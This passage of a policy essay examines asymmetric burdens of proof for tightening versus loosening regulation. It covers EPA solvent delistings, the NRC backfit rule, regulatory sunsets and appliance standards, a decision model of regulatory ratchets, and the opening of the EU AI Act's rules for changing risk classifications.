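The FDA still uses the clause. In November 2026, it revoked approvals for the use of three solvents, including methylene chloride, as color additives or in their production. It cited the clause and the industry's abandonment of the chemicals (Food Safety Magazine, *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives*, 2026). Consumer groups complained that technicalities could still let carcinogens into food (Zimmerman, *FDA revokes authorization of some chemicals used in food dye production*, 2026).

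### Two solvents that left the air toxics list

EGBE, which is used in paints and cleaners, also caused tumors in rodents. Under section 112, however, the EPA could consider how the chemical caused them. If a chemical causes cancer by damaging DNA, regulators usually assume that any dose carries some risk. But if the tumors result from some other injury that occurs only above a certain dose, lower exposures may be safe.

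EGBE did not seem to damage DNA, but there were signs that one of its breakdown products could at high concentrations. New research on this arrived after the EPA had proposed the removal, so the agency had seven outside experts review it in May 2004. They all agreed that DNA damage was not important in causing the tumors. They also thought it reasonable to expect that people would not develop such tumors, because the injuries that led to them in mice do not occur in humans. The EPA removed EGBE that November. It had much the same kind of evidence as the FDA later had on Red No. 3, but the law it was applying allowed it to base its decision on that evidence.

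MEK, another common solvent, was a harder case because nobody had done the standard two-year cancer study in animals. One opponent of removal wrote that an "absence of data should not conclude an absence of toxicity". The EPA replied in the Federal Register (2005) that most tests for genetic damage were negative and that MEK's chemical structure gave little cause for concern. While the agency was finishing the rule, early results suggested that a related solvent, MIBK, was a weak carcinogen. The agency compared the two molecules, concluded that the danger probably came from a branch in MIBK's structure that MEK lacks, and had three outside reviewers check the reasoning.

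For effects other than cancer, the EPA compared the highest long-term exposure near any plant with the concentration it considered safe to breathe for a lifetime. During the review, it lowered that concentration from a provisional 9 milligrams per cubic meter to 5. The highest exposure was still about a fifth of the new figure.

Critics also pointed out that these exposures reflected what plants actually emitted, which could be far less than their permits allowed. One plant emitted 500 tons of MEK a year but was permitted to emit 2,200. The critics' model predicted daily peaks of about 75 milligrams per cubic meter at the permitted level, compared with 10 in the industry's worst case. The EPA said it could not get the modeling runs it needed to check this figure. The objection is sound in principle, since a removal based on actual emissions is safe only as long as something keeps those emissions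 from rising.

The American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main trade association, filed both petitions, which by law had to include emissions data and exposure estimates. Companies also sponsored a separate assessment of MEK's risks to children. The government did much of the remaining work, including the mouse study of EGBE, the new safety value for MEK and the comparison with MIBK. The EGBE notice does not identify who funded the research that arrived in 2004. Industry funding is a reason for caution, but outside experts reviewed the main disputed points in both cases.

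Both removals took far longer than Congress intended:

| | EGBE | MEK |
|---|---|---|
| Industry files petition | August 1997 | November 1996 |
| EPA announces that the petition is complete | August 1999 | June 1999 |
| EPA proposes removal | November 2003 | May 2003 |
| EPA removes the solvent | November 2004 | December 2005 |
| Total | 7 years 3 months | 9 years 1 month |

The EPA has 18 months to decide on a complete petition. In each case it took about four years just to propose the removal. For MEK, this was partly because the agency was updating the safety value. Missing the deadline did not lift any restrictions, so the solvents stayed regulated throughout.

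### Exits that work and exits on paper

The process for removing air pollutants from the list works, though slowly, because a petitioner can find out in advance what it has to show and then gather the evidence. The test can also lead to a refusal. In July 2004 the EPA announced that it had a complete petition for MIBK from the same trade association, but MIBK is not among the four substances the agency has removed.

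Under the Delaney Clause, once the FDA has accepted that a chemical causes cancer in animals, no research on how it affects people can lift the ban. Only a new law can, and whether Congress passes one depends heavily on who asks for it. Congress changed the rule for pesticides after *Les v. Reilly* threatened products that many farmers used, but it has never done so for dyes, even though the judges in *Public Citizen* came close to inviting it to and the scientific premise that Flemming gave for the clause has weakened considerably.

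The test for removing an industry falls in between. It is based on risk, so evidence can in theory satisfy it, but a large industry has to show that every plant meets it, including the worst. A legislature that wants to make removal practical could let the cleaner plants leave the list separately, but it would then need a way to make sure they stayed clean.

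## Rules that put the burden of proof on tightening

Several US rules require the regulator to justify adding a protection or even keeping one. By contrast, taking a substance off a regulated list requires somebody to show that it is safe.

### The nuclear backfit rule

A nuclear plant can run for decades, and engineers learn about new ways for it to fail during that time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls it "backfitting" when a new requirement, or a new staff interpretation of an old one, makes a licensed plant change its equipment, design, procedures or organization. The text of the rule, eCFR's *Backfitting*, in effect makes the NRC answer four questions:

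1. Would the measure make a plant change something? If it only removes a requirement and leaves plants free to carry on as before, it is not a backfit and the rest of the test does not apply.
2. Is the measure necessary to make the plant comply with existing rules, or to give the public "adequate protection"? If so, the NRC can skip the remaining questions. It must always impose what adequate protection requires, and it may redefine what level counts as adequate.
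3. If not, would the measure bring a "substantial increase" in overall protection?
4. Would that increase justify the direct and indirect costs to the plant, including the cost of shutting it down for the work?

If the answer to either of the last two questions is no, the NRC can't impose the measure. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit struck down an earlier version of the rule because it might have let the NRC weigh costs even for measures needed for adequate protection. In response, the NRC reissued the rule the following year with the adequate protection exception in its present form.

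After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, the NRC considered these questions for three successive upgrades to the vents on some older American reactors. These reactors have small containments like those at Fukushima. If cooling fails, operators may need to open a vent to keep rising pressure from breaking the containment. At Fukushima, operators could not work the vents properly, and hydrogen explosions destroyed three reactor buildings.

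In March 2012, the NRC ordered plants with these containments to install reliable vents that would help prevent the core from melting. It classed the vents as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to justify their cost.

The second upgrade was to make the vents strong enough to work after the core had melted. This went beyond adequate protection, so it had to pass the full test. NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Reliable Hardened Containment Vents* (2013) concluded that it did, calling the upgrade "a cost-justified substantial safety improvement". The numbers alone did not support this conclusion, and the NRC also relied on qualitative factors, above all the relatively high probability that these containments would fail once a core melted. Another was how poorly anyone understood severe accidents, so the lack of evidence counted in favor of acting.

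The third upgrade was a filter on the vent to catch radioactive material. In 2012 the NRC's staff recommended filters while acknowledging that the calculated costs exceeded the benefits. The commissioners asked for more analysis, and the staff changed its mind. Satorius (2015), in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*, reported that any individual's risk of dying from cancer after such an accident was already less than a tenth of the NRC's safety goal. Filters therefore could not bring a "substantial" increase in protection, and would have cost far more than the calculated benefits. In August 2015 the commissioners voted 3–1 against even seeking public comment on requiring them, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Markey* (2015), a senator's statement criticizing the decision.

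Filters fail this kind of test because the accidents are so rare. The NRC put the cost of a filtered vent at up to $15 million, though Power Magazine also reported estimates of $30 million for the equipment. Suppose a filter would prevent $5 billion of damage in an accident that happens at a plant once in 500,000 years. The expected benefit is $10,000 a year, or $200,000 over 20 years. At $15 million, the filter would pay for itself only if the accident happened at least once in about 6,700 years. Operating experience at any one plant can't show which frequency is closer to the truth, so the decision depends on a model.

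Whether a new requirement meets the burden of proof also depends on which harms the NRC counts. The staff found that with filters, less land would become uninhabitable and fewer people would be displaced, but the safety goals cover only individuals' risk of death. Satorius notes that most countries were requiring filters at most of their plants, apparently because they considered it enough that filters would help in a severe accident.

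The NRC dropped other proposals after Fukushima, including one to require plants to be able to estimate radiation doses from several simultaneous releases. It judged the risk from such rare events too small for the gain to be "substantial".

Another proposal would have made written guidelines for managing a melted core compulsory. In *Chairman Burns Comments on SECY-15-0065*, Burns voted against it, noting that every operating plant already had such guidelines voluntarily. Compared with existing practice, a requirement would have added little protection, but it would have prevented plants from abandoning the guidelines later. In *NRC Rejects Recommendation to Require Nuclear Plant Owners to Establish Plans*, the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists called the NRC's cost-benefit analysis "defective" and wanted it to include the true costs of an accident like Fukushima.

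### The Congressional Review Act and "once in, always in"

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress strike down a recent agency rule through a resolution that needs only simple majorities and cannot be filibustered in the Senate. The president must sign the resolution, or Congress must override a veto. The agency may not then reissue the rule in "substantially the same form" unless a later law authorizes it.

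The Act applies to rules that loosen protection as well as rules that tighten it. In 2021, for example, Congress struck down a rule that had removed limits on methane from oil and gas operations. But when Congress strikes down a protective rule, the Act works as the reverse of a full ratchet, because it bars the agency from restoring the protection whatever the evidence.

This has now happened to part of "once in, always in", the policy that kept plants under the air toxics standards for major sources even after they cut their emissions. The EPA adopted the policy in a 1995 memorandum, so it was able to withdraw it with another memorandum in 2018. It wrote the withdrawal into its regulations in 2020. In September 2024, a new rule partly restored the policy for seven pollutants, including mercury. The rule applied only some of the major-source standards, according to the legislative database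 LegiPlex.

Senator John Curtis sponsored the resolution against the 2024 rule, arguing that the rule discouraged plants from cutting emissions. The Senate passed the resolution 52 to 46 and the House passed it 216 to 212. It became *Public Law 119-20* (2025) on June 20.

Researchers could test Curtis's argument by comparing how many plants cut their emissions to escape the standards after 2018 with how many let their emissions rise once they had escaped. But even if they found that mercury emissions had risen, the EPA still could not reissue the 2024 rule.

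The EPA might be able to issue a different rule, though the Act does not define "substantially the same". In 2017 Congress struck down a rule that required oil and mining companies to disclose their payments to governments. The Securities and Exchange Commission still had a statutory duty to issue a disclosure rule, and in 2020 it adopted a less demanding version. An agency in that position has good reason to choose a weaker rule the second time. Fully restoring the 1995 policy would be a considerable legal risk for the EPA, because that policy includes everything in the EPA rule Congress rejected and is stricter.

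### Expiry by default

Executive Order 14270, *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, which President Trump signed on April 9, 2025, would make energy rules expire unless officials renew them. It directs the Department of Energy, the NRC, the EPA, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and several other bodies to give each covered rule a "Conditional Sunset Date", as far as the law allows. For existing rules, the date is one year after the agency's sunset rule takes effect, and for new ones it is at most five years away. The agency must invite comments on a rule's costs and benefits before it expires, and may extend it for up to five years at a time if it finds that an extension is "warranted".

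The order lets the White House budget director exempt a new rule from the sunset requirement if the rule is deregulatory overall. A rule that removes protection can therefore be permanent, while one that adds protection has to be renewed.

Under *State Farm*, an agency has to explain why it is rescinding a rule. With a sunset date, the agency instead has to make a finding to keep the rule, which lapses if the agency does nothing. Whether a rule survives then depends partly on staffing. If an agency has 200 rules that expire every five years, it has to review 40 a year. If it has the staff to review only 25, 15 rules lapse each year, however useful they are.

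The order responds to a real problem, which is that agencies seldom reexamine old rules. A deadline would force them to review the rules, but it could do so without ending them. The drinking-water law, for example, makes the EPA review its limits every six years and leaves them in force in the meantime.

Agencies have so far applied the order narrowly. FERC's sunset rule took effect in December 2025, except for one provision, which FERC later rescinded after an objection. The NRC proposed sunset dates for several regulations. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* describes them as obsolete, though they included the NRC's rule on assessing aircraft impacts. The NRC also withdrew part of its plan after an objection.

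The Energy Department published its version in May 2026 as a "direct final rule", a fast procedure for changes that an agency expects nobody to oppose. It would have made 21 parts of the department's regulations expire after a year, including its protections for contractors' employees but not the appliance standards. One commenter objected that the regulations would expire even if the department never held the promised comment periods. The department withdrew the rule on July 9, four days before it was due to take effect, but an identical proposal is still pending, as the law firm Foley & Lardner explains in *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

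### The 2026 Process Rule proposal

The Energy Department also wants to make new appliance standards harder to justify. In 1996, it published its "Process Rule", which describes how it develops these standards, as guidance. The first Trump administration made the rule binding in 2020, and the Biden administration reversed this in 2021. The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2026), a proposal published on July 7, would largely restore the 2020 version.

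The statute already requires a new standard to save a significant amount of energy, to be technologically feasible, and to have benefits that exceed its burdens. The proposal would add several hurdles:

- The standard would have to save at least 2 quads (quadrillion British thermal units, about 2 percent of what the United States uses in a year) over 30 years, or cut the product's energy use by at least 10 percent. The 2020 version required 0.3 quads or 10 percent.
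- The department would have to compare the possible levels in what it calls a "walk up" approach. It has traditionally started from the most efficient level and worked down, so the change resembles the "least burdensome" test that Congress removed from chemicals law.
- Certain economic thresholds would apply as well.
- The department would have to follow fixed steps, including an early assessment, preliminary documents and minimum comment periods.

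The department would have to follow these procedures only when it might make a standard stricter. When loosening one, it could choose which to follow.

The savings threshold would be hardest to meet for products that use little energy overall. If all the pool heaters sold over 30 years would use 5 quads, a standard that cut this by 9 percent would save 0.45 quads and fail, even if it cost almost nothing. A 7 percent cut for a product that uses 30 quads would save 2.1 quads and pass.

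The department defends the unequal treatment partly by arguing that it has to predict costs and consumer behavior years ahead to tighten a standard, but can learn from "hindsight" when it loosens one. It adds that a stricter standard forces manufacturers to redesign products and production lines, whereas a looser one doesn't require them to change anything. The hindsight argument is reasonable for a standard that has been in force for years. But when the department tried to weaken its 2001 air-conditioner standard, manufacturers still had years before they had to comply, so there was no experience to learn from. Hindsight can also favor tightening, for instance if an earlier standard cost less than expected.

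BHI, a manufacturer that supports the changes, acknowledged that they would probably make new standards impossible to justify in more cases. It considers this appropriate because each new standard brings products closer to their theoretical limits and leaves smaller savings to be gained.

Mauer (2026), in *DOE's Proposed Energy Savings Threshold Would Have Blocked $100 Billion*, calculates that the threshold would have ruled out at least 30 past standards, which together save about $98 billion in operating costs. Where the department had published both the savings and the added purchase cost, the savings were more than three times as large. These figures are the department's forecasts, not measured savings, and about half the total comes from eight standards issued since 2023. The calculation also assumes that the department would have issued nothing instead, but for some products it might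 have chosen a stricter standard that met the threshold. Even so, the threshold would have blocked a large number of standards without considering cost.

The department's press release, *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026), promises a permanent change, but a later administration could repeal the Process Rule as the last one did. State agencies complained that the repeated changes had created market uncertainty. A separate statute bans weakening appliance standards. If the courts enforce that ban while the rule lasts, the department could not loosen standards and could rarely tighten them, so most would stay as they are.

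### Who loses when the evidence is thin

| Rule | Who must make the case | What happens if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from the air toxics list | Whoever wants the substance removed | The substance stays regulated |
| Backfit rule, beyond adequate protection | The NRC | The plant stays as it is |
| Process Rule proposal | The Energy Department, to tighten | The existing standard stays |
| Executive Order 14270 | The agency, to keep a rule | The rule expires |

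A ratchet and the backfit rule both leave existing law in place when the evidence is inconclusive, but they prolong opposite errors. A ratchet can keep a company paying for a restriction prompted by a false alarm, while the backfit rule can leave a plant's neighbors exposed to a missed hazard. A sunset date, by contrast, can change the law without new evidence. The table omits the Congressional Review Act's bar because evidence doesn't affect it.

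The case for putting the burden on tightening is strongest where a plant already meets strict rules. Its owner may have borrowed heavily on the understanding that an approved design would stay acceptable. Requirements that are cheap individually can also become very expensive together. Extra equipment can make a plant harder to run safely, and the NRC must consider this under the backfit rule. The NRC says its formal review ensures "discipline, predictability, and optimal use" of its own and the plants' resources.

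These arguments are much weaker where the existing rules were written before anyone understood the hazard. The investment is just as real, but there is less reason to think the current level of protection is right. Rare disasters are especially difficult because there may never be enough of them to provide the evidence the test requires.

The backfit rule deals with part of this problem through its exception for adequate protection, which the NRC used within a year of Fukushima. Executive Order 14270 has no equivalent. Under the order, even a rule against a grave and well-documented hazard expires if the agency does not extend it in time, unless another law keeps it in force.

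## How much evidence loosening should need: a decision model

A small model helps a government judge whether to worry more about false alarms or missed hazards, and how sure it should be before it loosens a rule.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Suppose a government must decide whether to restrict a solvent that may be dangerous. Four quantities matter:

- p is the probability that the hazard is real.
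- C is the cost of the restriction in each period.
- L is the damage if the hazard is real and the solvent stays unrestricted for a period. It is larger than C.
- n is the number of periods.

The government learns the truth at the end of the first period. It wants to minimize the expected total cost, and it counts later costs in full.

If the government can undo the rule, acting now costs C in the first period, while waiting causes an expected loss of pL. The choice doesn't affect later periods, because by then the government will know whether the hazard is real and will have the rule in place only if it is. The government should therefore act now when p exceeds C/L. With C = 10 and L = 200, the threshold is 5 percent.

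Under a full ratchet, a government that acts pays nC even if the solvent turns out to be harmless. If it waits, there is a probability p that it suffers the damage L and then pays for the rule in the remaining n − 1 periods. It should act only when

p > nC / (L + (n − 1)C).

With the same costs, this threshold is 20/210, or 9.5 percent, for two periods and 100/290, or about 34 percent, for ten.

In a ten-period model where a hazard has a 20 percent chance of being real, a government that can undo the rule acts at once. Its expected cost is 10 for the first period plus 0.2 × 90 for the rest, or 28. Under a full ratchet, acting costs 100 and waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × 290, or 58, so the government waits. This leaves the public unprotected for the first period and roughly doubles the expected cost.

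Officials who ignore costs that arise after they leave office would adopt the rule without this hesitation, at a cost of 100 instead of 58.

The 5 percent cutoff is the same for tightening and loosening, and it is low only because the damage is 20 times the cost. It can look like a ratchet because the government tightens on a 5 percent chance of harm but loosens only when it is more than 95 percent sure of safety. A conditional ratchet would set the cutoff for loosening lower than the one for tightening, for example at 1 percent.

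### When a ratchet is worth its cost

The case for a ratchet is that later governments make mistakes or give in to pressure. Once the rule is in place, let q be the chance that a later government lifts it for one period although the hazard is real. The public then suffers L but saves C. A full ratchet prevents this, which is worth pq(L − C) on average. In return, it prolongs a false alarm for n − 1 periods after the truth comes out, at an expected cost of (1 − p)(n − 1)C. The ratchet pays when

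pq(L − C) > (1 − p)(n − 1)C.

With q = 0.3 and ten periods, the left side is 57p and the right side is 90(1 − p), so the ratchet benefits the public when p exceeds about 61 percent. If the hazard has a 50 percent chance of being real, a government under a full ratchet would still adopt the rule, since 50 percent is above the 34 percent threshold for adoption, but the public would be better off if the government could undo it. If the hazard is certain to be real, the ratchet does no harm, because there is no false alarm to prolong.

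The 61 percent threshold depends heavily on how long a wrongful loosening lasts. If the rule stays off for four periods instead of one, the threshold falls to 28 percent. With a 30 percent chance of wrongful loosening in every later period, the threshold falls to 15 percent, however long the horizon. A ratchet therefore makes more sense for a rule that each new administration is likely to attack than for one that might lapse once, briefly.

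How fast the evidence improves also matters. If nobody ever learned anything more about the solvent, a government that was right to restrict it would never have a good reason to stop, and a full ratchet would do no harm. The sooner evidence shows that the restriction is unnecessary, the longer a ratchet keeps it in place after that point.

Nobody has a good estimate of q, partly because people disagree about which loosenings were wrong. The EPA's withdrawal of its decision to regulate perchlorate is an example. By 2020 the agency had a better model of how the chemical affects the thyroid, and it raised the concentrations that concerned it from 1–47 micrograms per liter to 18–90. It also updated its figures on how often perchlorate occurs, but only for California and Massachusetts, which had since set their own limits. California alone accounted for 320 of the 540 samples in which the original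 survey had found the chemical. In her separate opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Regan* (2023), Judge Pan accepted that new science could justify a withdrawal but called this dataset biased. The withdrawal relied on both a real advance in knowledge and what she considered a misuse of data, and a full ratchet would have kept the EPA from acting on either.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

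Economists have studied how permanent harm affects decisions under uncertainty. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when its future value is unknown. Development is permanent, whereas leaving the land alone keeps both options open, so the prospect of learning more is an extra reason to wait. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Economists call this added value of waiting "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

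This reasoning usually supports early protection because pollution can be irreversible, but under a full ratchet the rule is irreversible too. With the 20 percent hazard, a government that waited one period and learned nothing would adopt the rule anyway, at an expected total cost of 40 + 90 = 130, compared with 100 for acting at once. If it does learn the truth, waiting has an expected cost of only 58. The information is therefore worth 130 − 58 = 72, which is enough to make waiting the better choice. This 72 is also (1 − p)(n − 1)C, the cost of the ratchet in the inequality above, because a full ratchet prevents the public from using later information.

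Suppose that one unregulated period also leaves contamination that does damage of 50 in each of the nine later periods. The threshold for acting falls from 5 percent to 1.5 percent if the government can undo the rule, and from 34 percent to about 14 percent under a full ratchet. Lasting harm is a strong reason to act early, but a full ratchet still discourages early action. Lasting harm also makes a wrongful loosening more damaging, so if the loosening comes in the second period, the ratchet does more good than harm once p exceeds about a third, down from 61 percent.

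Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that information arrives with time whatever the decision-maker does. This assumption may fail for a solvent, because a ban ends people's exposure and researchers can no longer compare users with non-users. If the government could learn the truth only while people used the solvent, the threshold for a ban would be 34 percent even with no ratchet in the law, because after banning a safe solvent the government would never find out that it was safe. Animal studies or closely monitored use can reduce this problem.

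The model also assumes that the government cares only about average costs. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) drop that assumption in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*. In their model, people consume a good that may prove toxic, and the damage depends on how much they use over two periods. Scientists learn more between the periods. Gollier and his coauthors ask whether people should use less in the first period when they expect the science to improve.

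The prospect of better science favors waiting, because society can later fit its effort to the true danger. But a society that plans to adjust later also faces a more variable future, and cautious people prepare for that by cutting back now. The balance depends on people's risk aversion, which is how much they dislike risk, and their prudence, which is how much more they save when the future becomes riskier. The prospect of better science justifies earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

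For a standard family of utility functions, with relative risk aversion γ and consumption x, risk aversion is γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x. The condition is then γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. Economists often assume that γ is 1 or more, in which case the expectation of better science is no reason to cut back early and may be a reason to wait. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions "quite restrictive but plausible". Gollier and Treich conclude in *Option Value and Precaution* that the irreversibility argument for precaution has "a weak economic basis" because of such competing effects. The basic case for acting when pL exceeds C still holds, but the expectation of knowing more later doesn't by itself favor strict early rules.

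### Equipment that companies have already bought

Compliance costs can be irreversible even where the law allows loosening. Gollier and colleagues cite the economist Charles Kolstad, who observed that if a society invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is low, it cannot instantly reduce its stock of equipment.

Suppose there is no ratchet and the solvent rule still costs 100 over ten periods, but companies spend 50 of this on equipment at the start and 5 in each period to run it. Acting now costs 55 in the first period. Waiting costs p × (200 + 50) on average, because companies must still buy the equipment if the hazard is real. The government should act when p exceeds 55/250, or 22 percent.

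Once companies own the equipment, lifting the rule saves only the running cost. If the government expects to learn the truth in the next period, it should lift the rule now only if p is below 5/200, or 2.5 percent. If p is between 2.5 and 22 percent, it should leave things as they are, with or without a rule. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) discusses how the quasi-option value of Arrow, Fisher and Henry relates to Dixit and Pindyck's later theory of business investment, in which costs that a company cannot recover make it slow both to start a project and to abandon one.

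Switching costs can therefore justify a gap between the tests for tightening and loosening even when there is no reason to distrust later governments. The size of the gap should depend on how much companies have already spent. A warning label costs little to add or remove, so it justifies almost no gap. A standard that companies have not yet begun to prepare for also justifies almost no gap, which gives some support to agencies that want to reconsider a rule before its compliance deadline. Since the same costs also raise the threshold for tightening, they support the backfit rule as much as they support a ratchet.

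### How often alarms prove false

The value of a ratchet depends on what share of restrictions turn out to be false alarms. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 European Environment Agency report, looked for such cases. They compiled 88 that somebody had called false alarms, many of them from critics of precaution such as the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning a probability of at least 67 percent, that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases passed:

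- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had more corn planted because it expected a blight to return and destroy much of the harvest. It did far less damage than expected.
- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats through a mechanism that appears irrelevant to people.
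- In 1968 the FDA withdrew its approval of irradiated canned bacon, and for years it was reluctant to approve other irradiated foods. Later reviews found them safe to eat.

The list covers alleged mistakes, not all restrictions, so four out of 88 is not an error rate. About a third of the cases turned out to be real risks. Of those roughly 30 cases and the four false alarms combined, about one in eight was false, but regulators may not have acted on all the real risks.

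Another third were unresolved. Hansen and Tickner in effect put the burden of proof on whoever calls something a false alarm, and that burden is hard to meet. They note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. The EPA removed that substance, caprolactam, from its list of air pollutants in 1996. If the unresolved suspicions had on average an even chance of being groundless, about 15 would be unproven false alarms.

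Critics such as Wildavsky, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and John Graham, who oversaw regulation in George W. Bush's White House, worry about what society gives up through excessive precaution. Graham argues that caution after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident stopped the construction of nuclear plants and left the United States deeply dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that orders for new plants had fallen sharply before the accident, mainly for economic reasons, and that radioactive waste was also a legitimate concern. Their reply answers well the claim that fear of accidents alone ended construction, but it does not weigh the harm from the coal that utilities burned instead. The count also leaves out a major way restrictions can backfire, because it puts cases where fighting one risk creates another in a separate category.

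Even a reliable false-alarm rate would be hard to interpret. If a government acted on every hazard with at least a 5 percent chance of being real, it should expect 19 out of 20 of its rules for hazards right at that threshold to prove unnecessary. A very low rate of false alarms may therefore mean that governments act too late. Hansen and Tickner conclude that missed hazards are far more common than false alarms. But if governments followed their advice and acted earlier, they would adopt more unnecessary rules, and a full ratchet would cost more because it would keep those rules in place.

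False alarms also differ in how long they last. Officials suspended the swine flu vaccinations within months, after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and it soon became clear that the epidemic was not coming. The saccharin labels stayed until scientists slowly worked out what was happening in the rats. A ratchet would have made little difference to the vaccination campaign, but it could have kept the labels indefinitely.

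### Drinking-water limits since 1996

If regulators hesitate to adopt rules they cannot undo, the ban on weakening drinking-water limits should have led to fewer limits. At first sight, the record fits this prediction. The EPA set most of today's limits between 1986 and 1996, when the law required it to regulate 83 contaminants by 1989 and 25 more every three years after that (E&E News, *‘EPA was always bad on drinking water’*). Congress enacted the present ban on weakening in 1996. The EPA then regulated no new contaminant until its PFAS rule of 2024 (Salzman 2024, *Safe Drinking Water Act*).

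But the 1996 amendments also abolished the schedule and required the agency to analyze costs and benefits. Salzman gives further reasons for the slowdown. The early limits had dealt with the contaminants that were easiest to detect and treat. Many cleanups of polluted sites use drinking-water limits as their targets, so a strict limit can also greatly raise the cost of cleanups. The Defense Department, which faced such cleanups at its bases, pushed for a scientific review of perchlorate that slowed the process. These reasons seem enough to explain the slowdown without the ban on weakening.

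The appliance program has an equally strict ban on loosening, yet the Energy Department, working under regular deadlines from Congress, kept issuing tougher standards, including at least eight since 2023. This suggests that deadlines can overcome any reluctance to tighten that a ratchet causes, though appliance standards are also easier to justify because they often save buyers money.

The perchlorate case shows more directly what happens when an agency cannot reverse a decision to regulate. In *Regan*, the EPA warned that making such decisions irrevocable would lead to outdated rules. The majority answered that the agency could consider new science when it set the limit. Judge Pan objected that any limit, however lax, would still make water systems pay to test for a substance that the agency no longer thought worth regulating.

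That is roughly what happened. In January 2026 the EPA (2026) proposed a limit and found that the limit's benefits would not justify its costs. Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* lists the options as 20, 40 or 80 micrograms per liter. The Republic reported that the agency expects fewer than one in a thousand water systems to exceed the proposed limits. The EPA must sign a final rule by May 21, 2027, according to its *Perchlorate in Drinking Water*. Whether this is a false alarm is still disputed, and NRDC's *The EPA’s Proposed Tap Water Standard for Rocket Fuel Perchlorate Threatens Millions* argues that even 20 micrograms per liter would not adequately protect public health.

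An agency that can tighten a limit but never relax it has a reason to start with a lax one, so a full ratchet could make new rules weaker as well as rarer. The perchlorate case is poor evidence of this because the EPA did not want a limit at all. Future evidence may be no clearer, because the EPA's new reading of the drinking-water procedure would, as Vargas notes, create a second opportunity for lawsuits, which could slow new limits whatever the effect of the ratchet.

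### The ratchet effect

Economists use "ratchet effect" for a different problem, in which good results lead to tougher demands. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes planners who base a factory's next target partly on its current output. The factory's managers then have to weigh the reward for producing more now against a harder target later.

In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (a 1983 report, published as an article in 1985), Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole model this as a two-period game. A firm has either high or low productivity, and only the firm knows which. The planner wants even a low-productivity firm to operate, so it offers terms on which such a firm breaks even and a high-productivity firm makes a profit. If a high-productivity firm produces a lot in the first period, the planner can tell what kind of firm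 it is and offer harsher terms in the second. The planner cannot credibly promise to ignore what it learns, so the firm may hold back. The planner can respond by paying more for output in the first period.

A company under an environmental rule can be in the same position. Suppose a factory may emit 100 units, and its engineers find a way to cut emissions to 60 at a cost of 2 a year. The factory would get a one-time subsidy of 10 for making the cut. If the limit stayed at 100, it could make the cut for a year, collect the subsidy and come out 8 ahead. But if the regulator responds by lowering the limit to 60 for the next nine years, the factory pays 20 in total to earn 10, so it does better not to reveal that it can make the cut.

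This can happen without a ban on loosening, because it requires only that the regulator tighten the limit. A ban makes it worse when the company isn't sure it can sustain the improvement, since the regulator couldn't relax the limit if the new method proved unreliable. A ban may still encourage cheaper compliance, as Legal Planet argues, but a company can find a cheaper way to meet the current limit and still hide how far below that limit it could go.

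The evidence on ratchet effects comes mostly from production and pay. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, observed substantial ratchet effects in laboratory experiments, but these nearly disappeared when firms or workers had to compete. The size of the effect is less certain outside the laboratory, because Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, show that the tests in earlier studies could detect a ratchet effect where none existed.

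If the experimental result carries over to regulation, hiding should be easiest for a company with no close rivals. Competitors can expose each other, as when makers of other solvents petitioned the EPA to list 1-bromopropane. A fixed term also discourages hiding. A factory with a five-year discharge permit can benefit from an improvement until renewal, so it has less reason to hide one early in the term than in the final year.

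## Adding and removing duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, has separate tests for adding some of its duties and for removing them. These tests bind the European Commission, the EU's executive, which can change parts of the Act by itself. The European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments), which passed the Act, can change it without meeting these tests, and in July 2026 they postponed much of it.

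The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers (the companies that develop them or market them under their own name) must manage risks, keep logs, check their data and allow for human oversight. Some other systems only have transparency duties. For example, chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine. All other systems have no duties, and the Commission estimated their share at 85 percent when it drafted the Act.

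A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its use is listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk".

The main tests for changing a classification are:

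| Change | Who must make the case | Test | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a high-risk use | Commission | Risk "equivalent to, or greater than" that of listed uses | The use stays off the list |
| Remove a high-risk use | Commission | It "no longer poses any significant risks", and overall protection does not fall | The use stays on the list |
| Add an exemption | Commission | "Concrete and reliable evidence" of harmless systems, and overall protection does not fall | No new exemption |
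| Delete an exemption | Commission | "Concrete and reliable evidence" that maintaining protection requires it | The exemption stays |
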